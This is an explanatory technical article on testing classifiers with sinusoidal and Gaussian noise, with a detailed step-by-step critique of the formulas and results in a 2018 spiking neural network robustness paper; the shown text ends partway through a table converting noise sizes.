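# Sinusoidal and Gaussian noise as robustness tests for classifiers

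## What a noise test measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. A noise test adds noise to inputs with known labels and counts how many the classifier then gets wrong. Gaussian noise shifts each number in the input by its own random amount, drawn from the bell-shaped normal distribution. Sinusoidal noise adds values from a sine function, either as a regular wave across the whole input or with a new random phase for each number.

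Sinusoidal and Gaussian noise both imitate disturbances in real signals. Gaussian noise can appear in photographs taken in low light, according to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Recordings of the heart's electrical activity pick up interference of both kinds. In *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) imitate the hum of the power supply with a 50 Hz sine wave and two of its harmonics, and the electrical activity of muscles with Gaussian noise limited to 20–500 Hz.

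Other testers want to know whether a classifier would withstand a disturbance that someone deliberately chose to cause an error. This is a separate property, and a good result in random noise is weaker evidence of it than one might expect.

### Inputs, boundaries and perturbations

A classifier takes a list of d numbers as input. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image has three brightness values for each pixel, so d = 3,072. The classifier is a function f that maps every point of d-dimensional space to one of K labels. It divides the space into regions, one or more for each label, and the surface where regions with different labels meet is the decision boundary.

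The true labels also divide the same space, and the two partitions never match exactly. The error region is the set of points where f gives the wrong label. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) describes the part of this region that matters near an image as the volume between the classifier's boundary and that of a perfect classifier.

A noise test changes the input but not the trained classifier. The tester adds a perturbation δ, a vector with as many components as the input x, and the classifier receives x + δ. In a Gaussian test, each component of δ is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In a sinusoidal test, the components follow a sine function with amplitude A.

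Noisy images must also be clipped, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. The protocol in *ConwayNet* (2026) puts brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, adds the Gaussian noise, clips the result (values below 0 become 0, values above 1 become 1) and rounds down to the levels of an 8-bit image. Clipping makes the perturbation that reaches the classifier smaller than the one the tester sampled. This difference grows from negligible to large as the noise gets stronger.

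### The size of a perturbation

Three measures of size are in common use. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest single component in absolute value. The root-mean-square (RMS) size is the typical size of one component, ‖δ‖₂/√d.

The squared entries of δ = (0.1, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3) are 0.01, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.09, which add up to 0.36. Its ℓ2 norm is therefore 0.6, its RMS size is 0.6/√4 = 0.3, and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.5. The vector (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3) has the same ℓ2 norm and RMS size, but its ℓ∞ norm is 0.3. A limit of 0.4 on the ℓ∞ norm would therefore allow the second vector but not the first.

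The ℓ2 norm of the noise also depends on d, the number of components. An RMS size of 0.1 corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 when d = 4 and 5.54 when d = 3,072. Someone who compares "noise of 0.1" with "an attack of size 0.5" may be comparing the size of one component with the length of a whole vector. If so, at d = 3,072 the noise is about eleven times as large as the attack. The brightness scale can also mislead, since σ = 40 on a scale from 0 to 255 is σ = 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1.

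### Three questions about errors near an input

A Gaussian noise test adds many random perturbations to a correctly classified input and counts how often the classifier then makes an error. A sinusoidal noise test can add one fixed sinusoidal pattern to every correctly classified input and count how many are then misclassified. An adversarial test checks whether any perturbation up to a given size causes an error. If the region of misclassified inputs is narrow, nearly all the Gaussian perturbations may miss it, even though a small perturbation in the right direction would reach it.

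The random walks correspond to noise accuracy, the share of noisy inputs that the classifier labels correctly:

noise accuracy = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from the stated noise distribution

Here y is the true label of x. For a single input, this probability is called probabilistic robustness. Noise accuracy measures the volume of the error region, with each part weighted by how often the noise lands there.

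The fixed step corresponds to the fool ratio. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) defines it as the share of images whose label changes when one and the same perturbation v is added to all of them:

fool ratio = P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) )

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, use this measure for sinusoidal patterns. They add a single-frequency wave to every image in a batch, with a stated limit on the wave's ℓ∞ norm, and compare the classifier's labels before and after.

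Adversarial accuracy is ideally the share of inputs for which f(x + δ) = y holds for every δ with a norm of at most ε. An input fails if the nearest point of the error region lies within ε, however small the region around that point may be. The misclassified point is then an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same error region to define both the probability that a noisy input is misclassified and the distance to the nearest error. Geometry ties these two quantities together more closely than a two-dimensional picture suggests, but a tester still has to measure them separately.

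Noise accuracy and adversarial accuracy also differ in how reliable their measured values are. Random sampling gives an estimate of noise accuracy that is as likely to be a little high as a little low. Nobody can try every δ, so in practice adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs for which a stated attack finds no error. A better attack can only lower this share, so the published figure is an upper limit on the true adversarial accuracy.

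The fool ratio compares the classifier's new answer with its old answer rather than with the true label. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates these two comparisons and warns that confusing them has produced apparent contradictions in the literature. An image that the classifier misclassifies the same way before and after the perturbation lowers the accuracy but does not raise the fool ratio. A perturbation that corrects a mistake raises both.

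For a classifier with two labels, accuracy on perturbed inputs can be calculated from the accuracy on clean inputs, A, and the fool ratio, F, if the noise changes correct and incorrect predictions at the same rate. It equals A(1 − F) + (1 − A)F, and Liu derives an equivalent formula. For A = 0.90 and F = 0.05, the result is 0.86. Real classifiers are unlikely to meet the equal-rate condition, because the inputs they misclassify and the inputs whose labels flip both tend to lie near the decision boundary. The formula also may not hold with more than two labels, because one wrong answer can change to another.

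### The assumption that the label survives

To mark an answer to x + δ as wrong, the tester has to know the correct label for x + δ. Testers almost never check this label. They reuse the label of x and assume that the noise hasn't changed it, an assumption Ford and colleagues state explicitly.

A perturbation with a small norm can still change an image's true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19. When they added random noise with the same norm to the original, the image still plainly showed a goldfinch. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, show the same thing with the ℓ∞ norm. Gaussian noise and blur preserve an image's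 label at a size where another perturbation changes its class. Random noise is the safer choice in this respect because it very rarely turns an image into a different class.

Random noise hides the information needed to classify a picture. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), five people sorted photographs into 16 categories, where guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. They scored 80.5% without noise, 75.1% at a noise width of 0.1, and 16.8% at a width of 0.60. They saw each photograph for only 200 milliseconds, so people with more time might do better. Still, a classifier's wrong answer at a width of 0.60 is weak evidence of where its boundary lies, since the picture may no longer contain the answer. The strongest Gaussian setting in *ConwayNet* is σ = 1.20 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which turns about two out of three mid-grey values pure black or pure white.

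Within one test, the assumption can also hold for some labels and fail for others. A heartbeat on an electrocardiogram has a tall central spike, the QRS complex, with a small P wave before it and a T wave after it. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) includes traces with Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 decibels, where the signal has about four times the power of the noise. The noise hides the P and T waves but not the spikes, so a label based on the timing of the beats still holds. But a missing P wave is one of the signs of atrial fibrillation, and a reader of such a trace cannot tell whether the wave is missing or hidden. Li and colleagues found that some of their own classifier's failures were on recordings so noisy that too few recognisable heartbeats were left to classify.

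Looking at the noisy inputs before running a classifier can show whether they are still readable. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, did this for a test of models that answer questions about pictures of geometric and physical scenes. They drew one example of each of 34 kinds of scene at four noise levels, including zero. Inspectors marked each of the 136 combinations readable if a person could still recover what the question asks for, and all 136 were. The test program excludes unreadable combinations and halts if a mark is missing. Because one example stands for all 20 test images of its kind, a few unreadable pictures could have been missed, but the check takes little effort and rules out the worst case, in which the score reflects destroyed pictures.

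### The sampling error of an accuracy

A measured accuracy comes from a limited number of trials. If a share p of n independent trials is correct, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

and the true value lies within about two standard errors of the measured one in 95% of cases. The colour experiment in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* supplies an example. People saw a colour photograph of a cat 120 times and clicked on "cat" 93 times, so p = 0.775. The standard error is √(0.775 × 0.225/120) = 0.038, and the 95% range runs from roughly 70% to 85%. A difference of three points between two such results means nothing. Halving the error takes four times as many trials.

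The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Ten noisy copies of one photograph give less information than ten different photographs, because an image close to the boundary tends to fail in many of its copies. The formula also breaks down at the extremes. If no trial fails, it gives a standard error of zero, even though the true failure rate is still uncertain.

### Training against noise, and checking a defence

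Gaussian augmentation, one of two training methods often discussed with these tests, adds Gaussian noise to training inputs so that the classifier learns to give each noisy copy the label of the original. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) keeps half of every training batch clean and adds noise to the other half, while Ford and colleagues draw a new σ at random between zero and an upper limit.

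Adversarial training replaces the random noise with a search. At each step, an attack looks for the perturbation within a set norm that most increases the classifier's loss (its numerical penalty for error), and the training then adjusts the classifier to lower the loss at that point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write this procedure as a minimum over classifiers of a maximum over perturbations.

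Noise tests are a common way to compare models, but the comparison is fair only if every model receives the same noisy inputs. Jawaid and colleagues ensure this by computing the random seed for each image from its file name, so the noise on a given image is identical for every model and on every machine. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* takes the simpler approach of distributing the corrupted images.

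The other use is to check a claimed defence against adversarial examples. Many attacks find errors by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Some defences only make that gradient vanish, so the attack stalls and adversarial accuracy looks high even though the nearest error is no farther from the input. Testing with random noise does not require a gradient, so Ford and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also report its accuracy on noisy and otherwise corrupted images. A defence that has moved the decision boundary away from the inputs should make fewer errors on those images too, and one that shows no gain deserves suspicion.

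## One published pair of sinusoidal and Gaussian terms, checked step by step

A claim that a classifier withstood sinusoidal and Gaussian noise is hard to judge without the formulas for the two terms. Yang, Zhang and Liu published both formulas, with results on four classification tasks, in *Robustness of classification ability of spiking neural networks* (2018; accepted by *Nonlinear Dynamics* in 2015). They concluded that neither term reduced accuracy significantly. The formulas show that the sinusoidal term is not periodic and the Gaussian term is not Gaussian, which changes what the accuracy figures mean.

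### The network and the XOR task

Neurons in a spiking neural network exchange brief pulses, called spikes, instead of continuous numbers. Each neuron adds up the effects of the spikes it receives and fires a spike when the total crosses a threshold, so the timing of a spike can carry information.

Yang and colleagues trained their networks with SpikeProp, a method that Bohte, Kok and La Poutré (2002) introduced in *Error-backpropagation in temporally encoded networks of spiking neurons*. Each neuron fires at most once per input. Training adjusts the connection strengths so that the output neurons fire closer to their target times.

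The simplest of the four tasks is XOR, short for "exclusive or". Its inputs are the four corners of a square. The corners (0,0) and (1,1) belong to one class and the corners (0,1) and (1,0) to the other, so no single straight line can separate the classes. The network receives each number as the time of a spike:

firing time = L · (x − Min)/(Max − Min)

Min and Max are the smallest and largest values the input can take, here 0 and 1, and L is 6 ms. A perturbation of 0.1 therefore moves a spike by 0.6 ms. The output neuron should fire at 16 ms if the two inputs are equal and at 10 ms if they differ.

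The network has three input neurons, five hidden neurons and one output neuron. Two of the input neurons carry the two numbers, and the third marks the starting time. Every connection consists of 16 parallel links, each with its own delay and weight, for a total of 320 weights.

Yang and colleagues chose to perturb the corner (1,1). They noted that adding the same value to all four corners would only move the whole square. They generated 400 perturbed samples to plot the distribution, but used only 160 for testing to save computing time.

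### The sinusoidal term

The formula for the sinusoidal perturbation is

x̃ = x + A sin(2πy)

The amplitude A is a constant of at most 1, and y is a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each component of x. Yang and colleagues do not name the distribution of y, but the natural choice is the uniform distribution, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

With this choice, 2πy is a random angle on a full circle. A component of the perturbation, δ = A sin(2πy), is at most t for exactly those angles whose sine is at most t/A. They make up the following share of the circle:

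P(δ ≤ t) = 1/2 + arcsin(t/A)/π, for −A ≤ t ≤ A

The derivative of this expression is the probability density of δ:

p(t) = 1/( π √(A² − t²) )

This is the arcsine distribution. Its density is lowest at zero and grows without limit towards −A and A. A sine curve is steep where it crosses zero and flat at its peaks, so a randomly chosen angle more often gives a value near a peak. Two-thirds of the components exceed A/2 in absolute value, 29% exceed 0.9A, and only 6% are smaller than 0.1A.

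The average of sin² over a full circle is 1/2, because sin² and cos² have the same average and always add up to 1. The RMS size of the perturbation is therefore A/√2, or 0.354 for A = 0.5.

The same distribution is standard in measurement science. JCGM (2008), guidance from the international committee for guides in metrology, assigns it to any quantity that cycles sinusoidally between two known limits with an unknown phase. The distribution's variance is (b − a)²/8 for limits a and b, or A²/2 for limits −A and A. The sampling method in the guidance is to take the sine of 2π times a uniform random number, as in the formula above.

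Yang and colleagues said they chose their perturbations because they expected perturbed points to be more common closer to the original, and because real disturbances may be periodic. The sinusoidal term fits neither reason. Most of its values lie near the extremes, so perturbed copies of (1,1) collect near the edges and corners of a square with sides of length 2A. Only one copy in nine lands in the central quarter of the square's area.

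The random-phase sine term is also not periodic, because each component has its own random y. One component gives no information about the next, and the energy is on average the same at every frequency, which makes the term white noise. By contrast, 50 Hz mains hum in a recording repeats every 20 ms, and its values 10 ms apart are equal and opposite. A tester who wants a periodic disturbance has to choose a frequency and compute all the components from one wave. This does not make sense for some inputs, such as the length and width of a petal, which have no order in time or space.

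Below their general formula for a perturbation, Yang and colleagues suggest a different procedure, in which an input (a, b) becomes (a + σ, b + σ), with the same shift in both components. This is hard to reconcile with their formula for the sinusoidal term, which has a separate y for each component. Whether the shift is shared or separate has little effect on the size of the noise, but it strongly affects whether the perturbed points keep their labels.

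### The Gaussian term

Yang and colleagues print the Gaussian perturbation as

x̃ = x + x(I − exp(−r²/2) · sgn(l))

For each component, r is a random number between 0 and an upper limit r*, which the paper varies from 0.1 to 0.5. The factor sgn(l) is either +1 or −1. The paper calls I an identity matrix, and for a single component it acts as the number 1.

This formula cannot be what they used. Suppose that x = 1 and r = 0.5, so that exp(−r²/2) = 0.882. With a positive sign, the perturbed input is 1 + (1 − 0.882) = 1.118, a modest change. With a negative sign, it is 1 + (1 + 0.882) = 2.882, nearly three times the original. Reducing r moves this second result even further from the original, towards 3 as r goes to zero. If both signs are equally likely, only a quarter of the perturbed copies of (1,1) stay near (1,1), and the others land near (1,3), (3,1) or (3,3). But in the paper's plot of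 the samples, the points are densest near (1,1) and spread out as r* increases.

Moving one bracket resolves the contradiction:

x̃ = x + x(1 − exp(−r²/2)) · sgn(l)

The sign now determines only whether the input grows or shrinks, and the change vanishes as r goes to zero. This version matches the plot, so the paper's program probably uses it.

The distribution of this perturbation again follows from a change of variable. Let s = 1 − exp(−r²/2) be the relative change in the input, and let r be uniform between 0 and r*. The change s is at most t exactly when r is at most √(−2 ln(1 − t)), which gives

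P(s ≤ t) = √(−2 ln(1 − t)) / r*

p(t) = 1/( r* (1 − t) √(−2 ln(1 − t)) ), for 0 < t ≤ 1 − exp(−r*²/2)

If both signs are equally likely, half of this density lies on each side of zero. Stretching the curve by the size of the input x gives the density of the perturbation itself.

Putting a uniform random number r into exp(−r²/2) does not produce a Gaussian random number, though the function's bell shape presumably explains the term's name. The density of this scaling term is infinite at zero and ends abruptly at a maximum, while Gaussian noise has a density with a finite peak at zero and can take arbitrarily large values. Gaussian noise also has the same distribution for every input, but this perturbation is proportional to the input, so an input of 10 moves ten times as far as an input of 1, and an input of 0 never moves. On XOR, the term can shift (0,1) in only one direction and leaves (0,0)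 where it is. In an image, it would change bright areas and leave black ones untouched, unlike a camera's electronic noise, which also appears in dark areas.

### How the two terms compare in size

At r* = 0.5, the largest setting, the scaling term shifts an input of 1 by at most 1 − exp(−0.125) = 0.118. Half of the shifts are smaller than 0.031, and their root-mean-square (RMS) size is 0.054. The sinusoidal term at A = 0.5 has an RMS size of 0.354, more than six times as large.

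Across their settings, the two terms barely overlap in size. Even at its maximum, the scaling term is smaller than the sinusoidal term at A = 0.1, whose RMS size is 0.071. The steps in r* also produce uneven steps in perturbation size. For small r, the relative change s is close to r²/2, so the RMS size is roughly r*²/√20, and doubling r* makes the perturbation about four times as large.

Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on XOR fell more under the sinusoidal term than under the Gaussian one. They suggested that the Gaussian samples did better because most of them were close to the original point. That closeness depends on the size of the noise as much as on the shape of its distribution, and their experiment cannot separate the two. A test of whether shape matters has to give both terms the same RMS size.

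### Results on XOR

The table lists the XOR results after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) by RMS size, computed for an input of 1. "Clean" is the accuracy Yang and colleagues report without perturbation.

| Term and setting | RMS size | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, A = 0.001 | 0.0007 | 90.50 | 91.00 | +0.50 |
| Scaling, r* = 0.1 | 0.002 | 92.00 | 88.62 | −3.38 |
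| Sine, A = 0.01 | 0.007 | 89.50 | 87.80 | −1.70 |
| Scaling, r* = 0.2 | 0.009 | 92.00 | 88.45 | −3.55 |
| Scaling, r* = 0.3 | 0.020 | 89.50 | 87.80 | −1.70 |
| Scaling, r* = 0.4 | 0.035 | 89.50 | 88.15 | −1.35 |
| Scaling, r* = 0.5 | 0.054 | 88.50 | 85.00 | −3.50 |
| Sine, A = 0.1 | 0.071 | 91.00 | 88.90 | −2.10 |
| Sine, A = 0.2 | 0.141 | 88.50 | 87.20 | −1.30 |
| Sine, A = 0.5 | 0.354 | 87.50 | 82.24 | −5.26 |
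| Sine, A = 0.8 | 0.566 | 87.50 | 85.58 | −1.92 |

The perturbations grow by a factor of 800 from the top of the table to the bottom, but the loss of accuracy shows no clear trend. The largest loss, 5.26 points, is at A = 0.5, and the loss at A = 0.8 is less than half that. A single run with 160 samples has a standard error of 2.6 points at an accuracy of 87.5% and 3.0 points at 82.24%, so both the fall at A = 0.5 and the recovery at A = 0.8 could be chance. Most of the perturbed figures are not whole multiples of 1/160, so they are probably averages over several runs or epochs and somewhat more precise than a single run. Yang and colleagues do not give the number of runs or the spread between them.

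The row for r* = 0.1 helps show how much the figures vary for reasons other than noise. No input moves by more than 0.005, which shifts a spike by at most 0.03 ms, less than the 0.1 ms time step in the simulation that Bohte and colleagues used for SpikeProp. A shift this small should make almost no difference, yet the reported accuracy falls by 3.38 points, about as much as at r* = 0.5. After 100 epochs of training, accuracy is 0.41 points higher with the same perturbation than without it.

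A trained network tested once on the four corners can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The published clean accuracies lie between 87.50% and 92.00%, so they must also be averages. They are all multiples of 0.5 percentage points after 50 epochs and of 0.25 after 100, as one would expect if Yang and colleagues counted correct answers on the four corners in every epoch of training, which gives 200 or 400 answers in total. The clean accuracy would then include mistakes made while the network was still learning, so longer training should raise it. But the mean clean accuracy in the scaling experiments is 90.3% for 50 epochs and 89.8% for 100. Yang and colleagues attribute the variation between their clean values mainly to the reordering of the training data after each epoch.

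Spiking networks can do better than 90% on XOR. Bohte and colleagues reported that a network with the same layout and learning rate reliably learned the task within 250 training cycles. In *Supervised learning based on temporal coding in spiking neural networks* (2016), a network with four hidden neurons learned a similar version of XOR in all 1,000 training attempts, each from new random weights. Yang and colleagues may have stopped training too early. If so, small perturbations could have changed the output of a network whose decision boundary was still moving, or left its existing errors unchanged.

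The two accuracy columns may describe different inputs. If the clean figure covers all four corners and the perturbed figure covers copies of (1,1), the gap between them could come from both the noise and (1,1) being easier than the other corners. A broken network that always fired at 16 ms would get 50% on the four corners and 100% on the copies of (1,1). Perturbing every corner and comparing each copy with its own original would rule out differences between corners as a cause.

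### Whether the perturbed points keep their label

XOR defines the correct label only at the four corners. A sensible extension gives any other point the label of the nearest corner. A copy of (1,1) then changes class if exactly one of its components falls below 0.5. If both do, it keeps its class, because the nearest corner is then (0,0), which has the same label as (1,1).

The scaling term never moves a component of (1,1) below 0.88, so every copy keeps its label. The sinusoidal term is also safe up to A = 0.5, since no component can fall below 0.5. At A = 0.8, a component falls below 0.5 whenever sin(2πy) is less than −0.625. The probability of this is

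1/2 − arcsin(0.625)/π = 0.285

If the components are independent, the probability that exactly one of them falls below 0.5 is 2 × 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.41. About 41% of the perturbed copies are therefore nearer to a corner of the other class. In another 8%, both components fall below 0.5, and the nearest corner still has the original label.

A classifier that always chose the label of the nearest corner would give those 41% a label different from the original, and so score 59%. Yang and colleagues report 85.58%, possibly because the network assigned a much wider region to the class of (1,1) than the nearest-corner rule does. Alternatively, the program may have shifted both components by the same amount, as the explanation below the general formula implies. All the copies would then lie on the diagonal through (0,0) and (1,1), and none would be nearer to the other class.

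Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the program or the individual answers. But if the shifts are independent, a high score at A = 0.8 is not clearly good. A network that scored 86% would be failing to respond to shifts large enough to move a point from one class to the other. One that scored 59% could be classifying the shifted points by the most natural extension of XOR.

### Results on Iris, breast cancer and Landsat

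The other three tasks use real measurements. The Iris data describe 150 flowers of three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. The Wisconsin breast cancer data contain 699 cases, benign or malignant, with nine measurements on a scale from 1 to 10. The Landsat data come from satellite images and include 4,435 training cases and 2,000 test cases. The task is to assign a pixel to one of six types of ground cover.

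For these tasks, a group of input neurons represents each measurement. Each neuron responds most strongly to a particular value, and its response falls off on both sides along a bell curve. The stronger its response, the earlier it fires, and a neuron with a weak response may not fire at all. The Iris network uses 12 input neurons for each of the four measurements. It has one output neuron for each of the three species, and the first to fire determines the predicted species.

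The next table compares the smallest settings of each term (A = 0.001 and r* = 0.1) with the largest (A = 0.8 and r* = 0.5). For the scaling term, it shows the longest training that Yang and colleagues tried.

| Data and term | Clean accuracy, smallest setting (%) | Clean accuracy, largest setting (%) | Perturbed accuracy, largest setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, sine | 96.50 | 88.50 | 87.58 |
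| Iris, scaling | 96.25 | 89.21 | 89.01 |
| Breast cancer, sine | 97.50 | 93.56 | 91.68 |
| Breast cancer, scaling | 97.40 | 93.54 | 91.60 |
| Landsat, sine | 85.50 | 83.10 | 82.04 |
| Landsat, scaling | 85.60 | 81.80 | 80.97 |

Within each row, the two accuracies at the largest setting differ by less than two points, which is the basis for the claim of robustness. But clean accuracy on Iris drops from 96.50% to 88.50% as A rises from 0.001 to 0.8, although the size of a perturbation cannot affect a test without perturbation. The paper has ten such series for the three datasets, counting each length of training separately, and clean accuracy is lower at the largest setting than at the smallest in all ten. If the differences were random, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand.

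Ordinary variation between training runs is too small to explain the fall. Bohte and colleagues trained SpikeProp networks on the same data and got test accuracies of 96.1% on Iris, 97.0% on breast cancer and 85.3% on Landsat, with reported spreads of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The clean accuracies at the smallest settings are close to these figures, but those at the largest settings are several points lower.

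The most likely explanation is that the training data was also perturbed. For Iris, Yang and colleagues write that they trained the network "with perturbed input data or clear input data", but they don't say which networks produced which column. A network trained on heavily perturbed data could well do worse on clean data. If this is what happened, the experiment measured how well a network performs after training on noise, rather than how well a network trained on clean data performs on noisy data.

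The result then depends on the choice of baseline. On Iris, the sinusoidal term at A = 0.8 lowers accuracy by 0.92 points relative to the clean accuracy in the same row, but by 8.92 points relative to 96.50%, the clean accuracy of a network that had been exposed to almost no noise. Measuring how noise affects an ordinary network requires training a single network once on clean data and testing it at every noise level. The paper does not include this comparison.

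The size of the perturbations is also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues do not state whether they rescaled the measurements before adding noise. The original breast cancer values run from 1 to 10, so a sinusoidal term with A = 0.8 changes a value by less than one step on that scale. If the measurements were first rescaled to between 0 and 1, the same term could change a value by 80% of its whole range. The scaling term also depends on the units, because it grows with the measurement. In the original units, with r* = 0.5, it shifts a measurement of 1 by at most 0.12 and a measurement of 10 by at most 1.18, so it can exceed the sinusoidal term for high values.

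In the Landsat experiment, it also matters whether the noise was added before or after the pixel values were averaged. Each case covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in four colour bands, and Yang and colleagues gave the network the average of the nine values in each band. Averaging nine independent perturbations reduces their RMS size by a factor of three. If they added the noise before averaging, the network received much less of it than the value of A suggests.

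### What averages can hide in a spiking network

In 10 of the 69 rows in the paper's result tables, accuracy is slightly higher with the perturbation than without it. A more detailed experiment on spoken commands shows why this doesn't prove that the perturbation did no harm. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) took 100 recordings, each stored as counts of events in 5 ms intervals, moved a single count to a neighbouring interval in every possible way, and ran the classifier on all 725,070 altered recordings.

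Average accuracy rose from 84.00% to 84.54% because changes that corrected a mistake outnumbered those that caused one, 9,031 to 5,157. But 13 of the 84 recordings that the classifier had originally labelled correctly had at least one change that caused an error, and five of those 13 accounted for 93% of the harmful changes. The figures in Yang and colleagues' tables are also averages, so they cannot show whether errors were spread evenly or concentrated on a few flowers or patients.

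More recent noise tests of spiking networks avoid some of the problems with the formulas. *Neuronal Self-Adaptation Enhances Capacity and Robustness of Representation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to the test images, with a stated σ between 0.04 and 0.20. Accuracy falls for every model as the noise gets stronger, the trend missing from the XOR results.

Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, also tested Gaussian noise with a stated σ, along with adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a standard spiking network scored 92.94% on clean images and 88.23% with noise of σ = 0.25. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255, or 0.016, reduced its accuracy to 0.78%. Zha and colleagues do not state whether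 they also trained their networks with noise, which could have raised the accuracy on noisy images. Even so, a spiking network can lose fewer than five points to random noise and nearly all its accuracy to a far smaller perturbation chosen by an attacker. Yang and colleagues ran no attacks, so their results cannot be used to judge how their networks would have performed under one.

### What the study supports

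Yang and colleagues reasonably worried that a network that stores information in the exact timing of spikes might be especially sensitive to small changes in its input. Their XOR experiment is some evidence against an extreme version of this worry. At A = 0.5, the perturbation moves input spikes by up to 3 ms, half the interval that separates a 0 from a 1, and no copy of (1,1) changes its label. The network still classified 82.24% of the samples correctly, and for this task the paper mentions perturbed samples only in testing. The result would be stronger if it covered all four XOR inputs.

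The other three tasks support a weaker conclusion. With the strongest sinusoidal perturbation, the networks correctly classified 87.58% of the Iris samples, 91.68% of the breast cancer cases and 82.04% of the Landsat cases. Small SpikeProp networks can therefore reach useful accuracy on inputs with this kind of random noise, though possibly only after training on similar noise. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks have "a certain anti-interference capability", and their data fit that modest wording better than the "strong anti-interference abilities" they infer from XOR alone.

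## Choosing the size and distribution of random noise

Ordinary Gaussian noise is simpler than Yang and colleagues' two terms because the tester sets only the standard deviation σ. But the same σ can produce very different tests, since its effect also depends on the scale of the pixel values, clipping, the file format and the image size.

### Adding Gaussian noise to an image

The procedure has four steps:

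1. Put the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Draw a perturbation δ from N(0, σ²I), which stands for d independent Gaussian components with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Add δ to the image x and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Apply whatever normalisation the classifier expects, run it, and compare its answer with the label of x.

The Python library yamle contains an adapted copy of the code behind ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted photographs. Its Gaussian noise function divides the pixel values by 255, adds the noise, clips, and multiplies by 255 again. The function does not check the scale of its input, so it also divides images that are already on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves no pixel brighter than 0.004. Even the weakest noise setting, σ = 0.04, is then about ten times the image's whole brightness range.

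Every classifier looks robust if noise with σ = 0.1, meant for a 0–1 brightness scale, is added to an image on a 0–255 scale. The noise's standard deviation is then only about 0.0004 on the 0–1 scale, and rounding to the nearest whole brightness level removes practically all of it.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used images of clothing that measured 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, but their corruption library required at least 32 × 32 pixels and values from 0 to 255. They padded each image with zeros, converted it to whole numbers and corrupted it. Then they cropped it, converted it back and clamped it to the original range.

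Normalisation can also cause confusion about the noise level. Many classifiers expect each colour channel to be normalised by subtracting its mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the divisor is 0.25, adding noise with σ = 0.1 after this step is equivalent to adding noise with σ = 0.025 before it. The tester also has to convert the clipping limits, since 0 and 1 no longer stand for black and white.

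Some papers also confuse the standard deviation with the variance, which is its square. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes noise "with variance equal to 0.26", made with the ImageNet-C code. In that code, 0.26 is the standard deviation at the fourth of five severity levels. A reader who took the description literally would use σ = 0.51, almost twice as much noise.

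*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) calls the same noise parameter both the variance and the standard deviation. It reports about 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a setting of 0.05, which is a mild test if 0.05 is the standard deviation and a severe one if it is the variance (σ ≈ 0.22). The accuracy is hard to interpret without checking the code.

### The length of a noise vector

The squared length of a Gaussian perturbation is the sum of its squared components. Each squared component has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the sum has mean dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2d). Taking the square root gives a length close to

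‖δ‖₂ ≈ σ√d

with a standard deviation of about σ/√2, however large d is.

For σ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, Gaussian noise vectors have an average length of 5.54 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and 95% of them have lengths between 5.40 and 5.68. With only four inputs, the average length is 0.19 and the standard deviation is still 0.07, more than a third of the average. The noisy images in a test at one value of σ are therefore all at nearly the same distance from the original.

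Uniform noise and the random-phase sine term also have lengths close to their RMS size times √d. The RMS size is a/√3 for a uniform distribution between −a and a, and A/√2 for the sine term. To match Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a tester therefore sets a = σ√3 or A = σ√2. The table gives the conversion for d = 3,072, before clipping. The largest Gaussian component varies from draw to draw, so the table shows its median, 3.69σ. For the other two distributions, the largest component is almost exactly a or A.

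| RMS size (Gaussian σ) | σ on a 0–255 scale | ℓ2 norm | Largest component, Gaussian | Largest component, uniform (= a) | Largest component, sine (= A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| 0.031 | 8.0 | 1.74 | 0.12 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| 0.040 | 10.2 | 2.22 | 0.15 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
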